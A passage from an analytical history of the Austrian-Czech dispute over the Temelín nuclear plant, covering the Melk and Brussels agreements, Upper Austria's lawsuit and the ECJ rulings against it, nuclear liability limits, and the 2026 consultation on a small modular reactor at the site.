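Schüssel and the Czech prime minister, Miloš Zeman, met in the Austrian town of Melk on 12 December 2000. Günter Verheugen, the EU commissioner for enlargement, mediated. After nearly seven hours they agreed on a protocol that gave Austria an information hotline, an early-warning system, talks on the plant's safety that included the Commission, and an environmental impact assessment of the whole plant. Commercial operation would not begin until these reviews were complete. In return, Austria promised to prevent further border blockades.

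Austria's environment minister, Wilhelm Molterer, explained the terms of the Melk protocol to parliament in a written answer in February 2001 (Bundesministerium für Land- und Forstwirtschaft, Umwelt und Wasserwirtschaft, 2001). Czech authorities had been assessing only 78 changes to the construction project. Under the protocol, they voluntarily widened the assessment to everything on the site, including the unfinished second reactor. Molterer thought the protocol's hotline met Austria's earlier demand for a "red telephone" between the governments.

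He also conceded that Austria had failed to obtain a halt to testing. The Czech side had promised only to postpone commercial operation, a term that Molterer said should be understood as in Czech law and international usage, and tests at full power remained possible. The first reactor began feeding electricity into the grid on 21 December 2000, nine days after the meeting. This was a serious gap in the protocol for people in Austria, because a reactor at full power can have the same accidents during testing as in commercial operation.

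### An impact assessment after construction

The assessment had to follow the EU directive on such assessments, and public participation had to meet the standard of the Espoo Convention, which the Czech Republic was still ratifying at the time. A Czech commission carried out the assessment, with observers from Austria, Germany and the European Commission. The Czech commission concluded in its documentation of April 2001 that, even on cautious assumptions, the accidents it had selected could not endanger public health in the Czech Republic, Austria or Germany.

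The Austrian government's experts rejected that conclusion. In *Gesamt-UVP Temelin*, Andreev, Baumgartner and colleagues (2001) objected that the Czech commission had neither defined a danger to health nor shown how it calculated radiation doses. The commission's original documents left out severe accidents. Two of the three accidents it had examined were less likely than a severe accident and would have had much smaller consequences. The accompanying health study covered normal operation within 13 kilometres of the plant and lacked data on thyroid cancer and childhood leukaemia, both of which radiation can cause.

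At Austria's request, the Czech nuclear regulator supplied more information on severe accidents in May 2001. The Austrian team used it to calculate possible effects on Austria, but still considered it insufficient. They also pointed out that a 1995 study for ČEZ had put the core damage frequency above 1 in 100,000 a year. The regulator, the State Office for Nuclear Safety, answered this kind of criticism in its *Position of the Czech Republic on the recommendations* (2001). It said that the study had used very conservative data, much of it generic to the reactor type, and that ČEZ had commissioned an update to reflect the plant as built. The figure was therefore weak evidence about the finished plant, but the Czech side did not yet have a better one.

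The two sides also disagreed about the option of not starting the plant. Andreev and colleagues left past spending out of their comparison because most of the money had already been spent, and assumed the first reactor was ready to run. They still found that operating it would earn ČEZ nothing extra at the electricity prices of the time. The Czech documents forecast that electricity consumption would grow by 5% a year, whereas the Austrians expected 1% to 2% over the next three to five years. The Austrians' economic case depended heavily on low prices, but wholesale prices rose steeply later in the decade.

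### From 29 concerns to seven safety goals

In the parallel safety talks, Austrian experts raised 29 concerns and Czech experts answered them. The European Commission's *Working Paper Summarising the Outcome of the Expert Mission with Trilateral Participation* (2001) records that the participants closed nine issues and referred ten to the regular meetings under the 1989 treaty. On the other ten, including the most serious, they had only narrowed their differences. The Commission's experts called the overall outcome positive, but their task was to help the two sides talk, not to judge whether the plant was safe.

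On 29 November 2001 the governments signed a second agreement in Brussels, the *Conclusions of the Melk Process and Follow-up*. FAOLEX's *Agreement between Austria and the Czech Republic* (2001), an entry in the UN food agency's database of national laws, lists the agreement's eight chapters, which cover the hotline, early warning, an energy partnership, safety, the impact assessment, commercial operation, the free movement of goods, and EU enlargement. Annex I set seven safety goals for Czech and Austrian experts to follow up together. DW reported 21 safety guidelines, the same as the number of measures in Annex II that came from the impact assessment.

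The table gives each goal with the positions that the two sides had taken in the talks.

| Safety goal in Annex I | Austrian concern | Czech answer in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| High-energy steam and feedwater lines | One burst pipe could break others beside it | Stresses are low and restraints would hold a broken pipe |
| Safety and relief valves | Valves could stick open when water passes through with the steam | Tests on similar valves show that they work |
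| Reactor pressure vessel | Sudden cooling could crack the vessel; no full analysis preceded start-up | Operating limits are conservative; a full analysis will follow |
| Inspection of the primary circuit | The ultrasonic methods could miss deep cracks | Factory tests were sound; qualification of the methods is under way |
| Qualification of safety equipment | Proof that equipment withstands accidents is incomplete | Qualification is effectively complete; some files need updating |
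| Earthquakes | Two major faults pass within 5 and 13 km, and the methods are outdated | The faults are inactive |
| Severe accidents | Hydrogen, molten fuel or rising pressure could defeat the containment | Analyses exist and new accident guidelines are in preparation |

Chapter VI kept commercial operation tied to safety. According to DW, the Czech Republic agreed to do whatever was necessary to meet the requirements before the plant resumed operation. But several of the remedies needed years. The Czech side had promised the full analysis of sudden cooling in the pressure vessel, for example, within five years. The first reactor nevertheless entered trial operation in June 2002 and the second in April 2003. The final building approval came only in November 2006. Austria could therefore argue that the Czech Republic had to complete every measure before commercial operation, while the reactors,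 legally still in trial operation, were already supplying electricity.

### The steam and feedwater lines

The first goal concerned the pipes that carry steam from the steam generators to the turbine and return water to be heated again. At Temelín, these lines run side by side for about 20 metres, at a height of 28.8 metres, between the containment wall and the main isolation valves, with no concrete walls separating them. If one burst, the escaping steam or water could throw the broken end sideways (pipe whip) and damage the neighbouring lines. Closing the isolation valves would not stop steam escaping from this stretch, because it lies on the reactor's side of them.

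The loss of several lines at once would cool the reactor very quickly. In a pressurised water reactor, colder water speeds up the chain reaction, and abrupt cooling also strains the steel of the pressure vessel. Austria feared that this could lead to a severe accident with a large radioactive release. Its experts wanted analyses of several pipes breaking together, and wanted ČEZ to rebuild the area so that one break could not cause another. They also criticised ČEZ for testing the circumferential welds of the steam lines on that level with X-rays only, and for re-inspecting just one of the 16 fixings that hold the pipe restraints.

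The Czech side answered that it had followed American practice and that calculated stresses in the pipes were very low. It said the designers had assumed breaks at the most vulnerable welds and had built restraints strong enough for the resulting forces. It added that tests in January 2001 had confirmed the quality of the equipment, and that inspectors would check all the restraints with qualified ultrasonic methods within four years.

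In June 2001, a working party of the EU Council, where member governments meet, supported part of the Austrian objection. It gave its highest priority to a recommendation that the Czech Republic demonstrate protection against such breaks to the standard widely applied in the EU, but it did not require walls or any other specific measure. This was the only recommendation specific to the Czech Republic given that priority, so the concern was more than an Austrian pretext.

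The State Office for Nuclear Safety reopened the safety case. ČEZ had to recalculate stresses, reassess the restraints and study the effects of several lines breaking together. It was to deliver its final report by the end of June 2002 and submit the case to the regulator by the end of September. By the September deadline, the first reactor had been in trial operation for more than three months.

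Nuclear Engineering International's *Attempt to control Temelin rejected* reports that Czech officials presented the "French/British solution" at the first follow-up meeting, and that the regulator intended to approve it. This solution treats the pipes as "Superpipe" sections, which are designed, manufactured and inspected to make a rupture so unlikely that the safety case need not assume one. It therefore met the EU recommendation without the reconstruction that Austria had demanded. It reduced the estimated probability of the accident, but the pipes still ran side by side, and its value depended on thorough inspections for as long as the plant operated.

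### Whether the agreements bind

Austria regarded both agreements as binding under international law and published the Brussels text in its official gazette as a treaty. In his answer, Molterer based this view of the Melk protocol on its last sentence and on a joint declaration he and the Czech foreign minister, Jan Kavan, had made in February 2001. Czech governments promised to honour the commitments but disputed that the documents were binding under international law.

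Under international law, whether a signed text is binding depends more on its content and the circumstances of its signature than on its title. In a 1994 ruling in a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain, the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a ministers' meeting were a binding agreement because they recorded commitments. The Court gave no weight to one minister's protest that he had never meant to conclude a treaty. Austria could apply that reasoning to the Brussels agreement, citing its detailed annexes and deadlines. The Czech side could reply that the text set out a political compromise and a programme of expert talks.

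No court could decide the question, because the Czech Republic had not accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over such a dispute. Austria therefore tried to bring the commitments into EU law through a protocol to the Czech accession treaty. The protocol would have had the same force as the treaty, and the EU's Court of Justice could have ruled on a breach.

Schüssel faced strong public pressure to secure this. In January 2002 the Freedom Party organised a petition to make Czech entry to the EU conditional on Temelín's closure, and about 915,000 Austrians signed it. Parliament had to debate the petition but did not have to follow it.

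At the Copenhagen summit in December 2002, Austria obtained only a joint declaration. Schüssel said that Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom, all producers of nuclear power, had refused to include a protocol. The EU then had no common safety standards for nuclear plants, so a protocol would have let EU judges enforce requirements at one Czech plant that applied to no other reactor. Radio Prague International's *Czech government satisfied with Temelin safety declaration* quotes a Czech representative as saying it was "very important to exclude the jurisdiction of the (European) Court". The declaration, which the negotiators attached to the accession documents, expressed both states' intention to fulfil the Melk and Brussels agreements but gave neither a right to sue.

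Austria lost its strongest means of pressure when the Czech Republic joined the EU in May 2004. After Temelín received its final building approval in 2006, the Austrian Parliament returned to the legal argument. In a resolution (*Entschließung*), it asked the government to demand proof that the Czech Republic had carried out every outstanding measure in Annex I, and to take all available legal action, including an international lawsuit for breach of the agreements. The government did not bring such a lawsuit. The province of Upper Austria had already sued the plant's operator in an Austrian court on different legal grounds.

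### The parliamentary commission of 2007 and 2008

Chancellor Alfred Gusenbauer and the Czech prime minister, Mirek Topolánek, chose a joint parliamentary commission instead. It met four times between July 2007 and June 2008, the last time in Melk. According to the Government of the Czech Republic's *Parliamentary Commission "Temelín" Declares Its Mission Completed* (2008), the experts resolved their differences over the calculated radiological consequences of exceptional accidents and over the instructions for managing severe accidents. Austria acknowledged that Czech experts had been ready to supply all the data it required.

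The agreements resolved the earthquake question only in part. In 1990 an IAEA mission had called seismic activity around the site "unquestionably low". Austria objected that nobody had used modern dating methods to establish whether the nearby faults were still active. The commission asked both governments to fund research towards a common scientific basis for assessing the risk. It also listed unresolved issues for experts to follow throughout the plant's operation.

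The members could not agree on the legal status of the agreements. Austria again called them binding under international law. The Czech government's English account records that the disagreement remained, although it also says the Czech side called the agreements "bilateral treaties" with which it fully complied, which sounds close to a concession. The commission declared its work complete, and both sides accepted that each state may choose its own energy policy and that neighbours have a legitimate interest in nuclear safety.

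A less conspicuous but longer-lasting result came in December 2007, when the governments amended their 1989 treaty to further implement the Brussels agreement. The Austrian Parliament's *Protocol between the Government of the Republic of Austria and the Government* requires the host state to give immediate notice of an incident that may release significant radioactivity across the border, no later than when it starts measures to protect its own population. The two states must also share monitoring data automatically and report lesser events when the public on the other side needs information.

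The amended treaty also covers new plants, increases in capacity and extensions of operating licences. Each state must tell the other about these plans early enough for it to comment, and the authorities must consider the comments. The treaty's binding force is not in dispute, unlike that of the Melk and Brussels texts. It was still part of Austria's federal law in June 2026, according to *Nukleare Sicherheit und Strahlenschutz (Tschechische R)* (1990) in RIS, the government's legal database. But it gives Austria only the right to be informed and consulted.

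### The Czech case and Austria's reply

International reviewers gave the Czech government considerable support. In October 2000 the Western European Nuclear Regulators Association described the improvement programme for Temelín as the most comprehensive ever applied to a VVER-1000. It expected the plant to be about as safe as operating western European reactors once ČEZ had resolved a few remaining issues. A 13-member IAEA team that spent three weeks at the plant in February 2001 praised emergency preparedness and the use of operating experience, but wanted improvements in industrial safety, quality assurance and the programme for checking the fuel. In November 2001, DW reported that the IAEA had confirmed the plant was safe to operate.

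These reviews make it hard to describe Temelín as an unimproved Soviet reactor. But they do not settle Austria's detailed objections, because the western regulators' favourable forecast depended on solving the remaining problems. One of these problems, the performance of the steam valves, was also on Austria's list.

The Czech government's other main argument was sovereignty. Verheugen supported it after the Brussels talks, saying that a sovereign nation had to be free to choose its own energy sources. The Commission's experts noted that in western countries licensing is the sole responsibility of the national authority. Austria accepted national sovereignty over energy policy, but held that it did not settle how much danger a state could impose on its neighbours. Austria's experts also accused the Czech regulator's representative of being unwilling to discuss important safety concerns openly,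 and argued that the start-up had gone ahead despite unresolved problems with the pressure vessel and the containment.

Czech officials also suspected that no safety measure would ever satisfy Austria. Years later, when Austria challenged British subsidies for Hinkley Point C, an anonymous Czech government source told the newspaper *Lidové noviny* that the case was part of a campaign against "nuclear energy as such", according to environmentsee.eu's *Austria makes roundabout attack on Czech nuclear energy*. Austria's own documents support the charge that it opposed nuclear power in general. In the *Entschließung des Nationalrates vom 21. November 2001*, adopted eight days before the Brussels agreement, the lower house of the Austrian Parliament asked the government to work for a Europe-wide exit from nuclear power and for high common safety standards at the plants that kept running.

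A state can hold both aims honestly, but the first gives the host reason to doubt that concessions will end the dispute. Austria's objection to a particular pipe layout could still be valid even though Austria opposes all reactors. The EU working party, which included states with nuclear plants, had shared part of that objection.

Critics also accuse Austria of inconsistency because it rejects nuclear plants but imports electricity from countries that run them. From 2001 until the early 2020s it usually imported more electricity than it exported, and some of the imports came from the Czech Republic. Molterer told parliament in 2001 that the government would prevent imports from Temelín as far as the law allowed. Once both states belonged to the EU's electricity market, the law left little room for a ban.

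Austria later responded by requiring suppliers to certify the origin of all the electricity they sell to consumers, with full effect from 2015. Suppliers can now prove on paper that they sell no nuclear power, but the certificates are traded separately from the electricity, so Czech and other foreign nuclear power can still flow through Austria's grid. The charge of inconsistency is therefore partly justified. It has little bearing on Temelín's safety, because buying some nuclear power does not make an accident there any less dangerous for Austrians.

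## Upper Austria's lawsuit against Temelín's operator

On 31 July 2001, while the two governments were negotiating the agreements of Melk and Brussels, the province of Upper Austria sued ČEZ, Temelín's operator, in the regional court in Linz. It sued as the owner of farmland and an agricultural college about 60 kilometres from the plant. Several private landowners brought similar suits. The judges had to decide whether a court in one country must respect another country's reactor licence.

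*Land Oberösterreich v ČEZ as* (2006), the first of two European Court of Justice judgments in the case, sets out the province's demands. The province wanted ČEZ to stop sending radiation onto its land beyond what a plant built to generally recognised technical standards would emit. Failing that, it wanted ČEZ ordered to end the danger of radiation beyond the same limit. If ČEZ could not modify the plant to comply, it would have to shut it down. The province valued the claim at €72,672.83 (one million Austrian schillings) for court fees.

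### The Austrian nuisance rule

Under paragraph 364 of the Austrian Civil Code, a landowner may forbid a neighbour from sending smoke, noise, heat and similar effects onto the land if they exceed the normal local level and significantly interfere with the land's usual use. Upper Austria argued that radiation was such an effect and that the mere risk of contamination already interfered with farming and teaching.

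Paragraph 364a makes an exception for officially authorised installations. A neighbouring landowner has no right to stop their emissions and can claim only compensation, which the operator owes even if it was not at fault.

Austria's Supreme Court, the Oberster Gerichtshof, had attached a condition to this exception. Under its *RS OGH 1975/2/18 4Ob619/74* (1975), a neighbour loses the right to an injunction only if the licensing procedure protected neighbours' interests as effectively as the ordinary procedure for industrial plants. In a 2012 note to a related principle (Oberster Gerichtshof, 1982), the court added that a licence has no legal effect on a party whom the authority left out of the procedure.

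Austrian landowners had sued over foreign nuclear plants before. In one case on JUSLINE, a legal database, a part-owner of a property in Freistadt sued Czechoslovakia to stop construction of four reactors near Budweis, evidently Temelín. In another, which reached the Supreme Court in 1988, a farmer tried to prevent emissions from the reprocessing plant planned at Wackersdorf in Bavaria (JUSLINE). Austrian courts had sometimes been willing to treat a foreign licence like an Austrian one, provided international law permitted the nuisance and the foreign licensing conditions were essentially equivalent to Austria's.

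The Supreme Court abandoned that approach on 4 April 2006, in a case about a nuclear plant abroad. It held that only Austrian authorisations counted under paragraph 364a. It reasoned that the exception balanced interests within one country, and it saw no reason for Austrian law to restrict Austrian owners' property rights for the benefit of a foreign economy. A plant with a valid Czech licence was therefore in the same position as an unlicensed one.

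The ruling was less favourable to landowners on the burden of proof. According to the Oberster Gerichtshof's *RS OGH 2006/4/4 1Ob5/06a* (2006), the claimant must prove that harm threatens "seriously and directly", even though the operator has far better access to the facts. That would have been hard to prove for a severe accident, which engineers on both sides expected less than once in many thousands of years, so Upper Austria might have lost in Linz even if the EU judges had not become involved.

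### Which country's courts could hear the case

ČEZ first argued that no Austrian court could hear the claim. Radio Prague's *Temelin issue before Austrian court* reports that ČEZ's lawyer, Wolfgang Moringer, called the suit incompatible with international law at the first hearing. In April 2002 the Linz court agreed that it had no jurisdiction. To apply paragraph 364a, it would have had to examine whether Temelín was properly authorised, which it considered a massive intrusion on Czech sovereignty. An appeal court reversed this decision in September 2003, and ČEZ took the case to the Supreme Court.

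The Supreme Court asked the EU judges to interpret the Brussels Convention, a treaty that allocated civil cases among member states' courts. The convention gave the state where land lay exclusive jurisdiction over disputes about rights in that land. If a nuisance suit counted as such a dispute, the Austrian courts had jurisdiction wherever the defendant was based.

NEI Magazine reported that Advocate General Miguel Poiares Maduro, an independent adviser to the court, thought property owners should be able to sue in either their own country or the plant's, and that the first court to receive the case should decide it. The British government supported ČEZ.

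The judges sided with ČEZ in case C-343/04 on 18 May 2006, holding that exclusive jurisdiction covered only disputes about who owns land or what rights exist in it. Nobody disputed the province's ownership, and the issues would have been much the same if a person had sued to protect their health. The usual practical reason for trying a case where the land lies also did not apply, because experts would have to do much of the checking at Temelín.

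The suit continued after the province lost in Luxembourg. With the exclusive jurisdiction rule ruled out, Austria's own rules on jurisdiction applied because the Czech Republic had not been a party to the Brussels Convention in 2001. Under those rules, a nuisance suit is heard by the court of the district where the affected land lies. In *TE OGH 2006/7/26 3Ob134/06m* (2006), Austria's Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof) therefore sent the case back to Linz. It found that state immunity did not bar the suit, although the Czech state owned 70% of ČEZ, and ČEZ no longer contested the point.

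### The reasoning of 27 October 2009

The Linz court suspected that the Supreme Court's rule that foreign licences did not count broke EU law. In March 2008 it referred a long list of questions to the European Court of Justice, mostly about the free movement of goods, the freedom of establishment and discrimination. Eleven judges sitting as the Grand Chamber, which hears especially important cases, answered in *Land Oberösterreich v ČEZ as* (2009), case C-115/08.

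The judges set aside most of the questions and decided the case under the Euratom Treaty. That treaty, unlike the main EU treaty, does not expressly ban discrimination by nationality. The judges held that the ban follows from the general principle of equality and therefore applies to nuclear matters too.

They then compared ČEZ with the operator of an authorised factory in Austria. The Austrian operator faced only claims for damages, while ČEZ, which held all its Czech authorisations, could be ordered to rebuild or close its plant. The Austrian rule depended on where a licence was issued, not on anyone's nationality. But companies that run plants in another member state usually come from that state, so the effect was the same as if Austrian law had explicitly treated foreign companies worse.

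The ban applied only if reactor licensing fell within the Euratom Treaty. The treaty has no chapter on nuclear power stations and does not empower the Community to authorise them, but it does have a chapter on protecting the public from radiation. In a 2002 judgment about the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the European Court of Justice had called it artificial to separate protecting public health from the safety of radiation sources. On that basis, the court concluded in 2009 that licensing came under the treaty so far as it served to protect public health.

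Unequal treatment can still be lawful if a state has a good reason for it. The judges rejected the protection of Austria's own economy outright, since purely economic aims cannot justify discrimination. The case for protecting life, health, the environment and property was more serious, and they answered it by describing the European system to which the Czech licence belonged:

- Euratom directives set basic radiation standards that every member state had to enforce.
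- The Commission had checked the radiation monitoring at Temelín in 2004 and 2005, and in November 2005 it gave a favourable opinion on the plant's plans for radioactive waste.
- Euratom and all its member states were parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety.
- During the accession talks, the Commission and the member states had assessed Temelín's safety and found it satisfactory, subject to improvements.

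If this system failed, Austria could ask for stricter standards or sue the Czech Republic in Luxembourg for breaking the treaty. Austria's rule ignored the Czech licence altogether, and so disregarded a system built to provide the protection Austria wanted. The judges therefore found the rule neither necessary nor proportionate. They told the Linz court to interpret Austrian law in line with this ruling or, if that was impossible, not to apply the conflicting provision.

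### What remained for the Linz court

In its German press release, *Urteil in der Rechtssache C-115/08 Land Oberösterreich / ČEZ as* (2009), the European Court of Justice summarised its ruling as requiring Austrian courts to take the Czech operating licence into account. World Nuclear News' *Austrian courts cannot shut Temelin* went further, reporting that courts have no authority over another member state. France had argued for a similar position at the hearing, but the judges did not adopt it. They ruled only that Austria could not give foreign plants less protection from injunctions than it gave its own.

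In a circular to ministries and provinces, *Urteil des Gerichtshofs der Europäischen Gemeinschaften vom 27. Oktober 2009* (Bundeskanzleramt, 2010), the Austrian Chancellery considered what the Linz court could still do after the ruling. The court could no longer automatically disregard foreign licences. The EU judges had not directly said whether it could still examine the Czech licence's equivalence to an Austrian one, or whether the Czech Republic would have to enforce the Linz court's decision. The Chancellery thought their reasoning would make such an examination considerably harder.

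No Austrian court issued an injunction ordering ČEZ to modify or close Temelín, and both reactors kept running. Upper Austria later turned to environmental law. By September 2019 the first reactor's operating licence was a year from expiry, and ČEZ was preparing to run the plant until at least 2060. According to the provincial government (Land Oberösterreich, 2019), the province's environment minister, Rudi Anschober, asked environmental lawyers at the university in Linz to examine the legal options. He relied on the EU court's Doel judgment of July 2019.

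### How well the reasoning holds up

*The Temelín-Judgement of the European Court of Justice* (Schärf, 2010) called the decision a milestone. *Euratom, the European Court of Justice and the Limits of Nuclear Integration* treats it as a ruling on who ultimately decides the level of radiation protection in the EU. Most of the criticism concerns the judges' answer on health and the environment, because in 2009 Euratom law contained detailed standards for radiation doses but very little on how safe a reactor had to be.

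The 1996 directive on radiation protection limited the public's exposure in normal operation and required each state to have a licensing system, but it did not specify how strong a containment had to be or how far apart steam pipes had to run. The Commission's checks in 2004 and 2005 concerned the measurement of radioactivity. Its favourable opinion on waste covered only normal operation and accidents "of the type and magnitude considered" in the data the Czech authorities had supplied, whereas Upper Austria feared worse accidents.

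The accession review is better evidence because it dealt with the reactors themselves. But it was a single assessment, made during political negotiations and without binding EU safety standards to apply. The lack of binding standards also weakens the remedies that the judges offered Austria. A member state can sue another for breaking Euratom law, but it could hardly win a case about the layout of pipes when no Euratom rule covered the subject.

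Another objection concerns the comparison between ČEZ and an Austrian factory. The Austrian government told the judges that the Linz court had misdescribed Austrian law, because even an Austrian licence gave no protection against an injunction if the neighbour had not been a party to the licensing procedure or if there was a serious risk to life or health. The Supreme Court's principle of 1975 supports much of this. Upper Austria had taken no part in the Czech licensing, so an Austrian plant licensed in the same way might have been just as open to an injunction. The European Court of Justice did not examine this argument, because when a national court refers a case to it, it must accept that court's account of national law. The Bundeskanzleramt complained that the outcome was foreseeable once the judges had adopted the Linz court's narrow reading.

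The Supreme Court's 2006 reasoning also involves more than protecting Austrian business. Landowners who must tolerate an authorised factory in their own country can at least vote for those who write the licensing rules, but an Austrian farmer cannot vote for those who write the Czech rules. The EU judges treated the case as a matter of economic interests and did not consider whether a person's duty to tolerate a risk might depend on having had a say in it.

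The ruling is easier to defend as a decision about equal treatment. Austria could still let landowners seek injunctions against all authorised plants, foreign and domestic, but it could not shield its own industry while exposing other countries' industry to closure. The alternative would also have been hard to manage, because landowners in several countries could have sued over the same reactor and their courts could have ordered incompatible modifications. Each court would have relied on experts who needed access to a plant abroad. The Czech government argued that member states must trust one another's authorisations and inspections. A common electricity market would be hard to run without some trust of this kind.

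The finding of discrimination is sound on the facts as the Linz court presented them. The rejection of the health defence is weaker because it relied on a system of protection that, in 2009, did not yet cover most of what could go wrong inside a reactor.

EU legislation now fills part of the gap. The member states adopted the nuclear safety directive in June 2009, four months before the judgment, but they had until July 2011 to put it into national law, and the judges did not rely on it. The directive requires an independent regulator in every member state and international reviews of the regulatory system at least once every ten years. The 2014 amendment added the objective of avoiding large and early radioactive releases. A court deciding the case today could therefore cite binding duties on reactor safety as well as dose limits.

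The change is smaller for Temelín than for a new plant because the 2014 objective applies in full only to reactors that received their first construction licence after 14 August 2014. At Temelín, the Czech regulator decides which improvements are reasonably practicable, and an Austrian landowner who doubts its judgement still has no European regulator to appeal to.

### What a foreigner could claim after an accident

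The 2009 judgment left Austrian landowners with a claim for damages, and how well this protects them depends on how much they could collect. The two main treaties on nuclear liability are the Paris Convention of 1960, to which most western European states with reactors belong, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which the Czech Republic joined in 1994. Both make the operator liable without proof of fault and shield its suppliers from claims. In return, they allow states to cap the operator's liability, and they normally give jurisdiction only to the courts of the country where the accident happened.

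Austria signed the Paris Convention but never ratified it, and it has not joined the Vienna Convention. Its Nuclear Liability Act of 1999 also makes operators liable without fault, but sets no cap on their liability. The act eases the burden of proving that radiation caused the damage and does not protect suppliers from claims under other laws. A person who suffers damage in Austria can demand that Austrian law apply, even if the reactor is abroad, and can sue in the Austrian district where the damage occurred.

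| Rules | Operator's liability for one accident | Where victims sue |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, 1963 text | At least US$5 million at the 1963 gold value | Country of the accident |
| Vienna Convention, 1997 protocol | At least 300 million special drawing rights (about €350 million), part of which the state may cover | Country of the accident |
| Paris Convention, as amended from 2022 | At least €700 million | Country of the accident |
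| Czech law | Up to 8 billion koruna (about €330 million) | Czech Republic |
| Austrian law | Unlimited | Austria, for damage there |

For members of a supplementary convention signed in Brussels in 1963, public money raises the total compensation available under the Paris system to €1.5 billion. The operator covers the first €700 million, the host state pays the next €500 million, and all the members together contribute the last €300 million. Czech victims have no such fund. ČEZ must carry insurance of at least 2 billion koruna, and the Czech state guarantees the rest up to the liability cap.

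These sums are small compared with the cost of a severe accident. In 2023 the Japanese government put compensation for the Fukushima accident at ¥9.2 trillion, more than €50 billion, not counting the dismantling of the reactors. If an accident at Temelín caused €2 billion of damage in the Czech Republic and €2 billion in Austria, and all the victims shared the Czech cap in proportion to their losses, each would receive about eight cents for every euro lost.

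Austrians might not even be entitled to that share. The 1963 text of the Vienna Convention does not clearly cover damage in countries that have not joined it. The 1997 protocol does, with some exceptions. It also extends the time limit for claims over death and injury from ten years to thirty, which matters because many cancers appear late. The Czech Republic signed the protocol but had not ratified it by the early 2020s.

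Under Austrian law the same victims could claim their full losses, but they might have trouble collecting the money. An Austrian court can order the seizure of property in Austria, but most of ČEZ's property is in the Czech Republic. EU rules normally require member states to enforce one another's civil judgments, but they also allow for specialised treaties such as the Vienna Convention, under which only Czech courts may decide these claims. A Czech court could refuse to enforce an Austrian judgment on that ground or on grounds of public policy. The Czech government raised the public-policy objection in the 2009 case, but the EU judges found it unnecessary to address. Even if Czech courts enforced such a judgment in full, the victims could collect only what ČEZ could pay, unless the Czech state chose to contribute.

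## The consultation on a small reactor at Temelín

ČEZ plans to build a third reactor at Temelín, and neighbouring states can comment on it before construction starts. They had no such chance with the first two, because Czech authorities assessed the whole plant only after the first reactor had started up. The new unit would be a small modular reactor, a type built largely in a factory and assembled on site. World Nuclear News' *Czech SMR environmental impact assessment submitted* (2026) gives an output of 470 megawatts for the chosen design, which is by the British company Rolls-Royce SMR. The IAEA normally calls a reactor small only if its output is no more than 300 megawatts. In *Když „small“ u atomového reaktoru neznamená malý*, a critical article in a Czech online newspaper, Sequens (2026) points out that the unit would be comparable in size and output to the reactors at Dukovany.

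### From the notice to the comment deadlines

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Date of ČEZ's notice of the project, the basis for scoping |
| 14 January 2025 | Bavaria sends Prague the German demands for the report |
| 7 July 2025 | The Czech environment ministry closes scoping |
| 9 October 2026 | The ministry sends Bavaria a German version of ČEZ's report |
| 4 December 2026 | Comment deadline in Austria |
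| 18 December 2026 | Comment deadline in Germany |
| End of 2027 | Expected end of the assessment |

Mynář (2024) wrote the notice, *Neue SMR-Kernkraftanlage am Standort Temelín*, for ČEZ at the consultancy Jacobs Clean Energy. Of its 155 pages, about six concern accident risks and one concerns effects abroad. A notice only has to outline the project and the topics that the later report will cover, so this is less of an omission than it seems. Austria, Germany, Poland and Slovakia sent comments on the notice.

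ČEZ then took 15 months from the end of scoping to deliver the report, which is more than 550 pages long. Anyone may comment within 30 days of its posting on the South Bohemian region's official notice board, according to Týden.cz's *Malé jaderné reaktory mají přinést zakázky českým firmám* (2026). People abroad have longer. In Germany the display period began on 19 October and lasts two months, according to a Bavarian environment ministry statement reprinted in Zukunft ohne Kernenergie's *Grenzüberschreitendes UVP-Verfahren „Neue SMR-Kernkraftanlage am Standort Temelín* (2026). Germans can write directly to the Czech ministry in German.

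Austrians send their comments to their provincial government, which forwards them to Prague. The campaign group atomstopp set up a website that opens a ready-made email for each province, so people only had to add their personal details. In its press release of 30 November, *Gefährliches AKW-Experiment in Temelin* (2026), atomstopp said that every objection counts. Thousands of identical emails can show a government how unpopular a project is, but the host state is not obliged to stop a plant, however many objections it receives.

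The Czech ministry must now obtain an expert review of the report and hold a public hearing before it gives its opinion. Even if that opinion is favourable, ČEZ would still need siting and construction permits from the State Office for Nuclear Safety. The notice gave dates of 2029 for a start and 2034 for operation, but World Nuclear News now reports a target in the second half of the 2030s.

### An assessment ahead of the design

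Stefan Kaineder, Upper Austria's environment minister, called the project a nuclear experiment and said nobody should give it a "blank cheque" while the reactor type was undecided. ČEZ had said in the notice that it had not selected a supplier and that the assessment did not cover the selection. It presented four designs: the Rolls-Royce unit, General Electric's BWRX-300, Westinghouse's AP300 and EDF's Nuward, which EDF was already redesigning.

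This part of the objection is now much weaker. ČEZ selected Rolls-Royce SMR in October 2024, the same month as the notice, and took a 20% stake in the company. The two have since signed contracts for early work at Temelín, and the 2026 report uses the Rolls-Royce unit as its reference. ČEZ may still be legally free to change supplier, but it would have to abandon the design of a company it partly owns.

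The other part of the objection is that Rolls-Royce has not finished the design. No such reactor exists, and ONR is still examining the plans in its generic design assessment, a three-step review that a design can undergo before anyone applies to build it at a particular site. Austria's Environment Agency, the Umweltbundesamt, commissioned an opinion on the notice from the Vienna consultancy ENCO. In *New Nuclear Source A SMR at the Temelín Site*, Tomic, Popa and Velicu (2025) report that the design passed the second step in 2024 without a "regulatory issue", ONR's term for a potentially fundamental problem. ONR did raise two lesser points, about the safety case and the probabilistic safety assessment, which the Austrian side considers essential for calculating how an accident could affect Austria.

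When Tomic and colleagues wrote, ONR was due to finish the third step in mid-2026. Sequens wrote in November 2026 that the result was still a year away, 18 months behind the original schedule. The British findings would then appear around the time the Czech assessment is due to end, roughly a year after Austrians and Germans had to submit their comments. Even a favourable British result would leave questions open, because Czech rules prescribe technical solutions in more detail than British ones. Tomic and colleagues expect the State Office for Nuclear Safety to repeat most of the review, and some features may have to change.

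Their opinion was much milder than the political campaign, and they did not ask the Czech Republic to give up the reactor. They called Temelín a prudent choice of site and the Czech safety rules modern. They considered the Rolls-Royce unit the most traditional of the four designs, which should make it relatively easy to license. They mainly recommended postponing the full assessment, especially of radioactive releases, until the detailed design was complete and the Czech regulator had accepted the main safety documents.

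The Aarhus Convention is a good reason not to wait that long. It requires public participation while all options are open, and once a company has paid for a detailed design and taken it through licensing, not building the plant is hardly an option. Austria faced this problem in 2001, when its experts argued against starting a reactor that was already complete. An early assessment gives neighbours more influence over whether to build but less information about the reactor. The obvious remedy would be to assess the project early and consult them again once the safety analysis exists, but the Espoo Convention provides for a second consultation only if significant new information emerges before work begins.

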